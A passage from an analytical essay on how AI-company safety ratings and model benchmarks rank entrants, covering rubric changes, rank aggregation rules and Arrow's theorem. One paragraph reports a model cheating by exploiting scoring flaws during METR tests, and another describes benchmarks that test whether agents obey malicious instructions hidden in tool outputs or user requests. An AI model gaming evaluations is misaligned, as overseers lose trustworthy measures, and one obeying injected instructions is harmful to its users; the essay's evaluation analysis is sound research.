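FLI's domain grades show the same pattern in more detail. Across the six domains, there are 121 cases in which two companies received different letter grades from each other in both editions, and their order reversed in ten. All ten reversals were among the 25 cases (40%) in which both companies were in the lower five, with none among the other 96.

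Of the ten reversals, five are in information sharing and seven involve Meta. Meta's grade for information sharing rose from D- to D+, while those of xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud fell, so Meta went from last to fourth. The safety-frameworks domain had no reversals.

FLI's winter ranking would have been much more stable with the 0.3-point tolerance window, which ties OpenAI with Google DeepMind and the five lowest-ranked companies with each other. That version orders 17 pairs of companies, and all 17 were in the same order in summer. The full ranking also orders the other 11 pairs, five of which reversed within eight months.

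### Has the company changed, or the rubric?

Some of the reshuffling probably reflects changes at the companies, since FLI credits Meta with a more detailed framework and reports no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. But FLI also changed how it produced the scores.

The indicators changed least. FLI kept all 35 from the winter edition and added two to the current-harms domain, one on major safety incidents and one on military use. Only two of the ten reversals are in that domain, so the new indicators can explain only a small part of the difference in the domain grades.

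The panel changed more, with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman leaving and Robert Trager joining. Because there are only seven or eight reviewers and each chooses how much weight to give the indicators, changing the members in effect changes the rubric slightly. The evidence changed too, because Meta started answering the questionnaire and xAI stopped.

Rankings changed more in Stanford's transparency index. Wan and colleagues note that six companies appear in all three editions: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Among these six, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth.

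The rest of the order changed almost as much. In 2023 Meta and OpenAI scored well above that edition's average, Google and Anthropic were near it, and AI21 Labs and Amazon were well below. These groups rank twelve pairs of companies, and by 2025 ten of those rankings had reversed. The two exceptions were that Google and Anthropic each stayed ahead of Amazon. AI21 Labs rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025, the highest score of the six.

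Some of the change in scores is real. Meta's score fell by 29 points between 2024 and 2025, and Wan and colleagues found that some companies had stopped disclosing things they used to disclose. Even AI21 Labs, which published its model's computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024, did not do so in 2025.

But the team also rewrote the indicators for 2025, adding several about how companies acquire training data, merging others, and reducing the number of topics from 23 to 18. The team collected public information in 2023, asked companies to submit reports in 2024, and did both in 2025. The indicators were the same in 2023 and 2024, yet in 2024 companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators, and this information accounted for about half of AI21 Labs' points.

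To see what it would take to separate the two causes, write s(R, E) for the score a company gets when an evaluator applies rubric R to evidence E. The change between two editions is then

s(R₂, E₂) − s(R₁, E₁) = [s(R₂, E₂) − s(R₂, E₁)] + [s(R₂, E₁) − s(R₁, E₁)]

The first bracket is the change in score due to new evidence about the company, judged by the new rubric, and the second is the change due to the new rubric, applied to the old evidence. Both contain s(R₂, E₁), the score the company would have received under the new rubric on the old evidence. Neither FLI nor the FMTI team has published those scores, so outsiders know the total change but can't split it into the two parts. Even the first bracket can include a change in how the evaluator obtained the evidence, as when a company starts answering a questionnaire.

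FLI and the FMTI team could better estimate, with fairly little work, how much of the change in their rankings comes from changes in their evaluations. FLI could remove the effect of the change in panel membership by recalculating both rankings using only grades from the six reviewers who served on both panels, and it could publish just the averages. The FMTI team could compare companies on indicators that have stayed much the same, such as the nine about computing power. SaferAI intends to keep its method fixed across updates to the frameworks, which would make changes in its future rankings easier to interpret.

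### The same evidence, another scoring rule

Evaluators' choices, such as how to weight the parts of a score, can also change the order without any new evidence. SaferAI's order depends heavily on the weights. For example, among the twelve companies Stelling and colleagues assessed, xAI ties for third on risk analysis and evaluation, ties for fourth on risk identification, and comes last on risk treatment.

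For most pairs among the five companies that FLI and the FMTI also rate, though, the weights hardly matter. OpenAI scores higher than Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI on all four dimensions, so no set of weights could put any of those three ahead. Anthropic scores at least as high as Google DeepMind and xAI on every dimension. Meta could overtake Anthropic if risk analysis had more than about 76% of the weight and the other dimensions shared the rest equally, but nobody is likely to propose that weighting.

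The order of Anthropic and OpenAI is more sensitive to the weights. Anthropic's lead comes mostly from governance, where it scores 49% to OpenAI's 35%. If the weight on governance fell from 25% to below about 19%, with the other three dimensions sharing the rest equally, OpenAI would come first. A modest change in weights would also reverse the order of Meta and Google DeepMind.

Evaluators must also choose how to count runs in which a model cheats, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol time horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated.

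Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol is slightly behind it on the lowest of its three figures, 11.3 hours, and far ahead on the other two. METR does not consider any of the three robust, and the difference between 11.3 and 12 hours is too small to mean much. Time horizons also measure capability, not safety. But the example shows that a scoring rule can change a ranking as well as the scores.

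No ordinal method would resolve a disagreement about how to score cheating. An order-preserving rescaling keeps tied models tied, but a rule about cheating changes each model's score according to how often it cheats, so two models with equal scores under one rule could be far apart under another. Someone has to decide how to score a dishonest success before the models can be ranked.

A similar problem came up in *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026), which compared ways of training small language models to behave safely when they use software tools such as web search or file management. The study averaged each model's failure rates on four safety benchmarks into a single risk figure. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the paper's own method gave an average risk of 28.2%. Three of the methods it was compared with had lower average risk, one of them 6.9%.

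All three of those models were broken. They repeated text or failed to call tools, and they scored zero on a test of basic tool use. A ranking by average risk alone would put them at the top because they couldn't do enough to cause much harm. Loye and colleagues mark these cases as training failures and exclude them when they pick the best method. A safety ranking needs some rule like this, and the cutoff it uses affects which model ranks first.

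### The same models, another benchmark

The study also shows whether the order of models depends on the benchmark. Loye and colleagues tested six versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the original and five trained in different ways, on four benchmarks that cover rather different dangers. Agent-SafetyBench tests for ten types of failure. InjecAgent tests whether a model obeys malicious instructions hidden in what a tool returns, AgentHarm whether it carries out openly harmful requests, and Agent Security Bench, as used here, whether it obeys malicious instructions inserted into the user's request. The table shows each version's percentage on each benchmark, where lower is safer, with its rank in brackets.

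| Version of Qwen3-8B | Agent-SafetyBench | InjecAgent | AgentHarm | Agent Security Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained with RUBAS | 16.3 (1) | 0.1 (1) | 0.0 (1=) | 47.3 (1) |
| Rewarded by simple rules | 29.4 (2) | 2.3 (2) | 0.0 (1=) | 65.0 (2) |
| Rewarded by a safety classifier | 31.8 (3) | 2.8 (3) | 2.2 (3) | 67.0 (3) |
| Trained to imitate safe examples | 43.8 (4) | 21.9 (6) | 8.1 (5) | 82.5 (4) |
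| Trained on pairs of better and worse answers | 52.8 (5) | 4.0 (4) | 6.2 (4) | 87.5 (5) |
| Original model | 61.1 (6) | 5.5 (5) | 52.9 (6) | 91.3 (6) |

This is much closer to what the hypothesis predicts. The original model's result ranges from 5.5% to 91.3% depending on the benchmark, but the order of the six versions changes little. Agent-SafetyBench and Agent Security Bench rank all six identically, and the lowest tau between any two benchmarks is 0.73.

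The main exception was the version trained on safe examples. This training made the model safer on three benchmarks but raised its failure rate on InjecAgent from 5.5% to 21.9%, which moved that version from fourth or fifth place to last. Loye and colleagues think it had learned what safe answers look like without learning to handle unfamiliar threats. A company whose AI system reads untrusted web pages would care more about that last place than about the generally good agreement between rankings.

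The choice of versions also explains part of the agreement. Loye and colleagues compared their method with weaker alternatives and an untrained model, so large differences were likely. Customers usually choose between models that different developers have already trained for safety.

The study includes one small comparison of the original Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and GLM-4.7-Flash, without the extra training. GLM-4.7-Flash is the safest on all four benchmarks, but the order of the two Qwen models depends on the benchmark. Qwen3-14B is safer on Agent-SafetyBench and InjecAgent, while Qwen3-8B is safer on AgentHarm and Agent Security Bench.

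### The same behaviour, another judge

AI systems now do much of the grading in tests like these by following a written rubric. Replacing the rubric or the AI that applies it is the closest equivalent to replacing a human evaluator.

Loye and colleagues tested four sets of rubrics on 200 tasks. GPT-5.1, Gemini-3-Pro and a large Qwen model each wrote one set, and people revised the GPT-5.1 set to produce the fourth. The tasks were benign, sensitive (legitimate, but risky if done badly) or harmful, and a model attempted each one eight times. The scores changed with the rubrics, and the human-revised set was generally stricter, but harmful tasks scored lowest on average under all four sets. On a scale from -1 to 1, the model always averaged above zero on benign and sensitive tasks and below zero on harmful ones.

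When GPT-5.1 wrote the rubrics five times, the average scores were about 0.52 for benign tasks, 0.48 for sensitive tasks and -0.30 for harmful tasks. Harmful tasks came last every time. Benign tasks came ahead of sensitive ones in four of the five runs and just behind them in the other. Large gaps also lasted across FLI's two editions, while small ones didn't. The experiment is weak evidence about whether new rubrics would reorder competing models, because it ranked types of task rather than models and the large gap made the order easy to get right.

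The individual scores were less stable than these averages suggest. A task's score differed by 0.12 on average between one GPT-5.1 run and another (giving harmful tasks half the weight), about as much as between the original GPT-5.1 rubrics and the human-revised ones (0.11). An evaluator who generates rubrics automatically would therefore do well to generate several sets and check whether the ranking changes.

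In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) looked at the order and level of scores separately. They gave the same small model two rubrics for judging whether an AI agent had done its job. One was a generic, handwritten rubric. For the other, called RubricForge, a language model repeatedly revised the generic rubric after seeing cases the judge had got wrong.

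They compared the judge's scores with the true results of 56 runs of an online shopping task, where a program had measured how well each purchase matched the request:

| Rubric | Spearman's rho with the true results | Kendall's tau | Average error of the score (scale 0 to 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generic | 0.370 | 0.314 | 0.288 |
| RubricForge | 0.410 | 0.347 | 0.336 |

With the revised rubric, the judge ordered the runs slightly better, but its scores were further from the true results. Quinn and colleagues explain that the judge tended to give decisive scores such as 0.2 or 1.0. Such scores separate good runs from bad ones but produce large errors when the true result is in between. They recommend this rubric for comparing agents, not for measuring how well an agent did.

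This supports one idea behind ordinal methods, that a judge can score levels less accurately and still rank better, but the evidence for better ranking is weak. If we ignore ties, a tau of 0.347 means the judge orders about 67% of pairs correctly, compared with 66% for the generic rubric. The difference in error was clear in a significance test, but the researchers report no such test for the difference in ranking. They also used only one small judge, and the task measured success at shopping, not safety.

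Neither rubric ranked the runs well, so agreement between their rankings would have been of little use. The judge also passed nearly half of the 47 failed shopping runs under each rubric (22 with RubricForge and 23 with the generic one).

### Unequal preparation

Hardt and his colleagues have also studied why language models change rank between benchmarks more than image classifiers did. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) compared 61 language models on 24 benchmarks. The rankings often conflicted, even between benchmarks meant to test similar skills. They agreed much better when the researchers first gave every model the same training for the benchmark.

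They attribute this to developers training language models on different material, which means some models have in effect practised for a given test and others haven't. The designs in *ImageNot* didn't have this problem because the researchers trained them all on the same data. Zhang and Hardt's earlier paper, *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024), found another cause of instability. The more the order of the models differs between a benchmark's tasks, the more its overall ranking changes when someone makes a trivial change, such as adding an irrelevant model.

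Giving every model the same training before testing isn't a good remedy for safety tests, because it measures how well a model could do afterward, not how safe the model is in the form the developer released to the public.

Company ratings have a similar preparation problem, because some companies help the evaluator and others don't. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Z.ai answered FLI's questionnaire for both editions and ranked in the same order relative to each other both times, which isn't surprising given how far apart their scores were. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud didn't answer it either time and still swapped places, after being 0.04 points apart in the winter edition.

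## Combining several rankings into one

FLI, SaferAI and the FMTI agree on the order of most pairs of companies, but making a single list requires a rule for the pairs on which they differ. Combining several rankings into one is called *rank aggregation*. Most of the rules come from the study of elections, and they work the same way with evaluators or benchmarks in place of voters.

### Borda, Copeland and Kemeny

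Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century that each item receive points for its place in every ranking. With n items, first place earns n − 1 points, second place n − 2, and last place none. The item with the most points comes first. Many AI leaderboards use the *mean win rate*, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins. This produces the same order as Borda's method when there are no ties.

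Copeland's method, from 1951, compares the items two at a time. An item beats a rival if more evaluators rank it above the rival than below. It earns one point for each win and half a point for each tie. The margin doesn't matter, so a 2–1 win counts as much as a 3–0 win.

John Kemeny's rule, from 1959, looks for the order that contradicts the evaluators least. Each possible order R gets a total

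total(R) = Σ_k D(R, R_k)

where R_k is evaluator k's ranking and D counts the pairs that the two rankings reverse, as in Kendall's tau. The order with the lowest total wins. Five companies have only 120 possible orders, so a computer can try them all. Twelve companies have 479 million, and for long lists the search can become impractical.

Here are the results for the five companies, using FLI's winter 2025 edition:

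| Company | Points from FLI, SaferAI, FMTI | Borda total | Rivals beaten (Copeland) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 3, 3, 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 2, 1, 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Meta | 0, 2, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| xAI | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

Kemeny's rule gives the same order. The evaluators agree on seven of the ten pairs and split 2–1 on the other three, so any order has at least three disagreements with them. The order in the table has exactly three. It differs from FLI on Meta versus xAI, from SaferAI on Google DeepMind versus Meta, and from the FMTI on OpenAI versus Google DeepMind.

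The agreement among the three rules adds no evidence about the companies, because all three start from the same three rankings. The compromise also wins only narrowly. Adopting the ranking of FLI, SaferAI or the FMTI would give a total of four disagreements in each case.

### The combined order or the unanimous order

None of the three evaluators published the combined order, though FLI's summer 2026 edition has the same order for a later period. A report could instead give only the *unanimous order*, which ranks a pair only if every evaluator ranks it the same way.

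The unanimous order puts Anthropic above the other four companies, OpenAI above Meta and xAI, and Google DeepMind above xAI. It does not rank three pairs: OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google DeepMind and Meta, and Meta and xAI. Anthropic must therefore be first, but OpenAI could be second or third, Google DeepMind anywhere from second to fourth, Meta anywhere from third to fifth, and xAI fourth or fifth. Using FLI's summer edition would also settle the order of Meta and xAI.

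The main argument for the combined order is that it uses more of the evidence. Two of the three evaluators rank OpenAI above Google DeepMind, which is some reason to think OpenAI is ahead. The unanimous order doesn't compare the two companies, so it can't help a customer choose between them. It is also fragile, because new evaluators can remove pairs from it but never add any. A fourth evaluator who carelessly put Anthropic last would remove four of the seven pairs. Anthropic would still beat every rival 3–1, so a combined order would keep it first.

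The argument against the combined order is that it hides the difference between a 3–0 and a 2–1 result. The list puts Anthropic above OpenAI and OpenAI above Google DeepMind, but it doesn't show that one evaluator disagrees with the second ranking. The 2–1 majorities are also weaker evidence than they would be if the evaluators had judged the same thing independently. FLI and SaferAI, which outvote the FMTI on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share indicators, and the FMTI measures transparency. If the next organisation to publish a rating also mainly measured transparency, the vote could easily become 2–2.

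The unanimous order is a more faithful report of what the evaluators found. The combined order is better understood as a best guess, and statistical models give some idea of how good a guess it is. Publishing the unanimous order with the votes on the three open pairs would take only a few more lines and would let readers who need a complete list build the combined order themselves.

### Mallows and Plackett-Luce

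Suppose the companies have a true order, R\*, and each evaluator's ranking is an imperfect copy of it. In the model that Colin Mallows published in 1957, an evaluator considers each pair of items separately and gets it right with probability p. If the answers contradict each other (X above Y, Y above Z, Z above X), the evaluator starts again. The probability of ending up with a ranking R is then proportional to

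φ^D(R, R\*), where φ = (1 − p)/p

In Mallows's model, each pair that an evaluator reverses relative to the true order multiplies the probability of that evaluator's ranking by φ, which is less than 1 if evaluators are right more often than wrong. If the evaluators are independent, the probability of all their rankings together is proportional to φ raised to the total number of reversed pairs. Kemeny's rule picks the order with the fewest reversed pairs, so it finds the most likely true order if the model is correct.

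For the five companies, the best-fitting value of p is about 0.82. If all orders were equally plausible beforehand, the combined order then has a probability of about 57%. Most of the other 43% is split among the three published rankings, each about 4.5 times less likely than the combined order. Three rankings are very little data for estimating p, and the calculation assumes that the evaluators are independent and equally reliable. FLI and SaferAI share evidence, so 57% seems somewhat too high.

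Mallows's model knows only the order of the items, so it treats first and second place as no easier to tell apart than fourth and fifth. The Plackett-Luce model (Duncan Luce in 1959 and Robin Plackett in 1975) instead gives each item i a positive strength w_i. An evaluator picks the first item with probability proportional to strength, then picks the second from those that remain in the same way, and so on:

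P(ranking) = Π_k w(k) / [w(k) + w(k+1) + … + w(n)]

Here w(k) is the strength of the item in place k. Under this model, the chance that an evaluator places X above Y is w_X / (w_X + w_Y), so evaluators often put items of similar strength in the wrong order but rarely do so when the strengths are very different.

When this model is fitted to the five companies, Anthropic's strength has no best finite value, because Anthropic came first every time and a higher strength always improves the fit. Software usually handles this by adding a mild assumption that strengths aren't extreme. The other four companies can be fitted without this assumption. If their strengths add up to 100, the best fit is about 70.1 for OpenAI, 21.7 for Google DeepMind, 5.7 for Meta and 2.5 for xAI, which is again the combined order. Under the model, another evaluator of the same kind would rank OpenAI above Google DeepMind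 with a probability of 76%, Google DeepMind above Meta with 79%, and Meta above xAI with 69%.

The model derives these strengths only from how often the evaluators disagree. They look like scores, but FLI's nearly equal scores for xAI and Meta don't affect them.

Borda and Copeland respond differently to evaluators' errors, though neither starts from a model of error. If one evaluator wrongly drops a company from first place to fifth, the company loses four Borda points. Under Copeland, it loses one vote against each of the four companies now ranked above it, which doesn't change its score as long as it still has a majority against each of them. With few evaluators, Copeland is therefore safer against a single badly wrong ranking. Borda makes better use of small differences when there are many evaluators whose errors cancel.

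Caragiannis, Krimpas and Voudouris, in *How effective can simple ordinal peer grading be?*, studied online courses in which each student ranks a few other students' exam papers. They considered all rules that use only the places a paper gets from its graders. Borda was the best of these rules when students ranked the papers perfectly, and close to the best when students made realistic mistakes.

All of these interpretations assume that there is one true order and that evaluators can get it wrong. Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, caution that this assumption may fail where people legitimately disagree. If the FMTI ranks Google DeepMind above OpenAI because Google disclosed more, and FLI ranks OpenAI higher because it took more precautions, neither ranking is mistaken, and the 57% doesn't refer to anything real.

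### Majority cycles

So far, majority votes on pairs of companies have produced a sensible order. This isn't guaranteed. Suppose three evaluators rank three companies as follows:

- Evaluator 1: X, Y, Z
- Evaluator 2: Y, Z, X
- Evaluator 3: Z, X, Y

X beats Y by 2–1, Y beats Z by 2–1, and Z beats X by 2–1. Each evaluator's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, a problem the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Borda gives each company three points here, Copeland gives each one win, and Kemeny's rule finds three equally good orders, so none of these methods can separate the companies.

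If three evaluators ranked three companies at random, a cycle would occur one time in 18. Evaluators who broadly agree produce fewer cycles, but conflicting measures can produce many. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) looked for cycles in HELM MMLU, a benchmark that records the accuracy and efficiency of language models on tests in 57 subjects. If accuracy, speed and brevity each count as one vote on formal logic, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4. They tried different sets of three measures and found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

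The Future of Life Institute's domain grades also come close to a cycle. If each of the six domains in the winter 2025 edition of its index counts as one vote, Z.ai beats Alibaba Cloud 3–2 and Alibaba Cloud beats Meta 2–1, with the other domains tied. But Z.ai only ties Meta, 2–2, because Meta has better grades for current harms and safety frameworks.

### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that the difficulty isn't specific to majority voting. With at least two evaluators and three items, no method can satisfy all five of these premises:

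| Premise | What it requires | A method that gives it up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Universal domain | The method works for every possible combination of rankings | Majority voting limited to rankings that can't produce a cycle |
| Social ordering | The result is a complete ranking, ties allowed, with no cycles | Pairwise majority, which can cycle; the unanimous order, which is incomplete |
| Unanimity (weak Pareto) | If every evaluator places X above Y, so does the result | Alphabetical order |
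| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The result for X and Y depends only on how the evaluators order X and Y | Borda, Copeland, Kemeny, Plackett-Luce |
| No dictator | No evaluator's order prevails whatever the others think | Using SaferAI's ranking alone |

The proof is short if there are three evaluators and we add that the method must treat all evaluators alike and all items alike. By independence, it has to decide each pair on its own, so it must have a fixed response to a 2–1 split. There are only three possibilities:

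1. It sides with the two. The cycle above then goes into the result.
2. It sides with the one. The result is the same cycle in the opposite direction.
3. It declares a tie. Suppose the evaluators rank X, Y, Z; X, Z, Y; and Z, X, Y. They split 2–1 on X and Z and on Y and Z, so both pairs tie, and a consistent ranking must then tie X with Y. But all three evaluators place X above Y, so this violates unanimity.

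Arrow's full proof also covers methods that favour particular evaluators or items without making anyone a dictator.

Universal domain is probably the easiest premise to question for benchmarks and safety ratings, since nobody expects every combination of rankings to occur. One well-known restriction is to *single-peaked* rankings, where the items can be arranged in a line so that each evaluator has a favourite spot and ranks items lower the further they are from it in either direction. An odd number of evaluators with single-peaked rankings can't produce a majority cycle. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures on HELM MMLU, and in 1,426 of them (41%) the rankings were single-peaked for all 57 subjects.

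The rankings from FLI, SaferAI and the FMTI are also single-peaked along the line Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, and all three put Anthropic first. But it's hard to see what quality this line could represent, and there's no reason to expect a fourth evaluator's ranking to fit it. These three rankings produce no cycle among the companies, but that may not hold in future editions.

### How a weak entrant can change the winner

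Most practical rules violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, so the order of two companies can depend on a third. Suppose three evaluators rank the companies X, Y, Z and two rank them Y, Z, X. The Borda count, which here gives two points for first place and one for second, puts Y ahead of X by 7 points to 6. If Z is removed, first place is worth one point and X leads Y by 3 to 2, even though no evaluator has changed their ordering of X and Y.

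| Company | Points from three evaluators | Points from two evaluators | Borda total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 3 × 2 | 2 × 0 | 6 |
| Y | 3 × 1 | 2 × 2 | 7 |
| Z | 3 × 0 | 2 × 1 | 2 |

Y wins by 7 points to 6, but without Z on the list, X would beat Y by 3 votes to 2. Z cannot win, because every evaluator ranks it below Y, but including it changes the winner. The two evaluators who rank Z between Y and X give Y a two-point lead over X, which would be only one point without Z.

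Copeland and Kemeny both put X first in this example, with or without Z. Including Z can change how they order X and Y only when the majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose two evaluators rank X, Y, Z, three rank Y, Z, X, and two rank Z, X, Y. X beats Y 4–3, Y beats Z 5–2, and Z beats X 5–2. Kemeny's rule overrides the narrowest majority, X over Y, and returns Y, Z, X, but without Z it would rank X above Y.

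The five-company order is fairly robust to adding companies. Google DeepMind would overtake OpenAI on Borda points only if three new companies ranked between them in the FMTI and none did in the other two rankings. Meta is only two points ahead of xAI, and FLI's full list of eight already has xAI above Z.ai and Meta below it. If SaferAI and the FMTI also rated Z.ai and both put it last, Meta's lead would shrink to one point.

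Benchmarks with more models are less stable. Gordienko and colleagues ranked the 15 most accurate models on HELM MMLU's high school world history subject by their average rank for accuracy, speed and brevity. They then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15. Claude-3-Opus fell from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5, because Llama-2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5. They found similar reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

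### The trade-off between diversity and stability

In a 2024 study of multi-task benchmarks, Zhang and Hardt measured how much adding models to a ranking can change the order of those already in it. They took eleven benchmarks that rank models by win rate and kept only the top fifth of the models on each. They then searched the other models for the set that would change the order of the top fifth the most when added back.

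They compared this instability with the benchmark's *diversity*, defined as 1 − W, where W is Kendall's coefficient of concordance among the tasks. Diversity is 0 if all tasks rank the models identically. The more diverse benchmarks were less stable. The correlation between diversity and instability was 0.61 when they measured instability by the share of reversed pairs and 0.50 when they used the largest move of any one model. On more than half of the benchmarks, some model moved at least half the length of the top group.

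The effect is smaller than it sounds. Seven of the eleven benchmarks had only 26 models, so their top groups had about five, and half that length is two places. Zhang and Hardt searched for the entrants that would disrupt the ranking most, so ordinary newcomers would disrupt it less. They also had to fill in missing scores, which makes their diversity figures less exact.

The trade-off also applies to averaging scores. In seven benchmarks that average scores, Zhang and Hardt replaced some correct answers on some tasks with random ones. This leaves the order of the models on a task essentially unchanged but pushes their scores closer together, so the task has less influence on the average. The correlation between diversity and instability was even higher for these benchmarks, at 0.96 for reversed pairs.

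By this measure, FLI, SaferAI and the FMTI have a diversity of 1 − 0.82 = 0.18, which is low compared with the average of 0.67 for three unrelated rankings. The trade-off suggests that choosing evaluators to cover a wider range of safety aspects would make the combined ranking less stable, even though covering different aspects is a good reason to have several evaluators.

*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) proposed a set of voting rules to replace average scores on AI benchmarks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) examined how many tasks a developer would have to train a model on to make it first overall under different rules, assuming that training on a task makes the model the best at it. On a benchmark with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the typical model needed 22 tasks under mean win rate, 13 under average scores and 12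 under pairwise majority.

Borda-type rules are therefore hard to game, although adding irrelevant entrants can easily change their results. Among the five companies, for example, if xAI tailored its policies and disclosures to two of the three evaluators and came first with both, it would beat every rival 2–1 and win under Copeland. Under Borda, if its place with the third evaluator didn't change, it would have at most 9 points and lose to Anthropic, which would have 10. To win outright, it would also have to come at least second with the third evaluator.

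### Companies that only some evaluators rate

The examples above use the five companies that all three evaluators rate, but the full lists are longer and quite different. The Future of Life Institute now covers nine companies, SaferAI twelve, and the FMTI thirteen. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the image-generation company Midjourney among the FMTI's thirteen, and neither of the other evaluators rates it.

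Averaging whatever ranks a company has can favor companies that few evaluators rated. Anthropic is first in FLI's winter 2025 list, first in SaferAI's and fourth in the FMTI's full index, so its average rank is 2. IBM is first in the FMTI and absent from the other two, so its average is 1 and it would top the combined list. Writer, second in the FMTI and also absent elsewhere, would tie with Anthropic. Ranks from lists of different lengths also aren't directly comparable, since last place is eighth in FLI's winter list and twelfth in SaferAI's.

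Average ranks also don't account for the strength of the other companies on each list. Suppose one evaluator ranks P, Q, R and another ranks R, S, T. Q, R and S all have an average rank of 2. But Q is above R and R is above S, so the two lists together imply the order P, Q, R, S, T. Kemeny's rule gives this order if we count disagreements only over pairs that an evaluator rated, because it is the only order with no disagreements. One shared company is enough to connect the lists here, but if either evaluator misjudged R, most of the order would be wrong.

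Copeland can use the same restriction to shared pairs. Plackett-Luce handles missing companies most naturally, because the probability that X ranks above Y depends only on their strengths, not on which other companies are on the list. Evaluators with different lists can therefore all contribute to estimates of the same strengths, and a company gets more credit for ranking above a strong company than above a weak one.

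But none of these methods solves the problem with IBM. The only evaluator that compared IBM with Anthropic put IBM ahead, so IBM wins that pair 1–0, as it does against every other company in the FMTI. Its Plackett-Luce strength has no upper limit, just like Anthropic's among the original five. Assuming that strengths aren't extreme would pull IBM back towards the middle, but its final place would then depend largely on that assumption, because the data contain no assessment of IBM's safety policies.

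The methods work best when ratings are missing by accident. In the exam study, Caragiannis and colleagues distributed the exam papers at random and gave each the same number of graders, so on average no paper gained or lost from who graded it. AI safety evaluators choose which companies to rate, often for reasons that bear on safety. SaferAI assessed the companies that had published a safety framework, so a company may be missing from its list because it has none. A method that treats the missing rating as neutral gives that company an advantage over one that published a weak framework and received a low score.

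For now, ranking only the five shared companies is the safest option. Other companies could appear in a separate list, each with the names of the evaluators that rated it.

### Choosing a rule by its consistency

Since Arrow's theorem rules out a perfect method, someone still has to choose one, and a person who knows the rankings could pick the rule that favours a particular company. Berker and colleagues suggest letting the data decide. Their procedure has three steps:

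1. Split the evaluators at random into two groups.
2. Apply each candidate rule to both groups separately, and count the pairs on which its two results disagree. A tie in either result counts as half a disagreement.
3. Repeat this for many splits, and choose the rule with the lowest average.

One way to judge a rule for combining rankings is by whether it would give roughly the same result with a different set of similar evaluators. The rules being compared must treat all items alike. Otherwise, a rule that always ranked items alphabetically would win, because its result would never change.

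Berker and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with a known true order, in which each of 100 evaluators ranked 10 of 100 items. When they generated the rankings from Mallows's model, Kemeny's rule was the most consistent and also came closest to the true order. When they used the Plackett-Luce model instead, fitting that model did best by both measures. In both cases, the procedure selected the most accurate rule without using information about how the rankings were generated.

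The results on real data vary more. For about 1,700 proposals to use a radio telescope in Chile, Borda and Plackett-Luce were about equally consistent and Kemeny was clearly worse, though the researchers had to stop each Kemeny search after 15 minutes. In 21 of 25 American local elections, at least one rule gave identical results for both halves of the voters, but it wasn't the same rule every time. Formula One has changed its points system twice since 1991, and both changes made the season's ranking of drivers more consistent across races.

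Consistent results can still be inaccurate, because if all evaluators overlook the same risk, the two groups' results will match but both will miss it. Voters or evaluators who know about the procedure might also change their rankings to influence which rule it selects, a problem Berker and colleagues leave for future work.

With three evaluators, the procedure has little data, since every useful split compares one evaluator with the other two. For the five companies, Borda's results for the two sides disagree on an average of 1.33 of the ten pairs. Copeland produces the same orders as Borda on every split, so the procedure can't separate the two methods. It does rank both above counting only first places, which averages 3 disagreements because it ties every company except Anthropic.

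FLI could make better use of this test. A panel of eight reviewers splits into two groups of four in 35 ways, and the test could also compare FLI's present average of grade points with Borda or other rules. Only FLI can run it, because the individual grades are confidential. FLI would also have to choose the splits carefully, since if a company has only three grades in a domain, all three could fall in the same group.

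## Combining grades without treating them as numbers

A ranking always has a first place, even if every company on it is careless. Letter grades can show that every company did badly, because each letter refers to a described standard. For existential safety, the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F. A ranking of the same results would put Anthropic and OpenAI joint first without showing how badly they did.

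*Grade methods* combine grades using only their order, not the distances between them, so they require weaker assumptions than averaging. They require stronger assumptions than ranking methods, because a C has to mean roughly the same thing to every evaluator. In Sen's terms, grade methods require evaluators to share levels but not differences.

### The median grade and majority judgment

The simplest grade method is to sort the grades a company receives and take the middle one. Francis Galton argued for the middle estimate in 1907, because a majority would consider any other value either too high or too low. Balinski and Laraki (2007), in *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*, built a complete method on this idea, which they call majority judgment:

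1. Sort each item's grades from highest to lowest. The middle one is its *majority-grade*. If the number of grades is even, take the lower of the two middle ones.
2. Rank the items by majority-grade.
3. If two items tie, remove one copy of the majority-grade from each and compare the majority-grades of what remains. Repeat until they differ.

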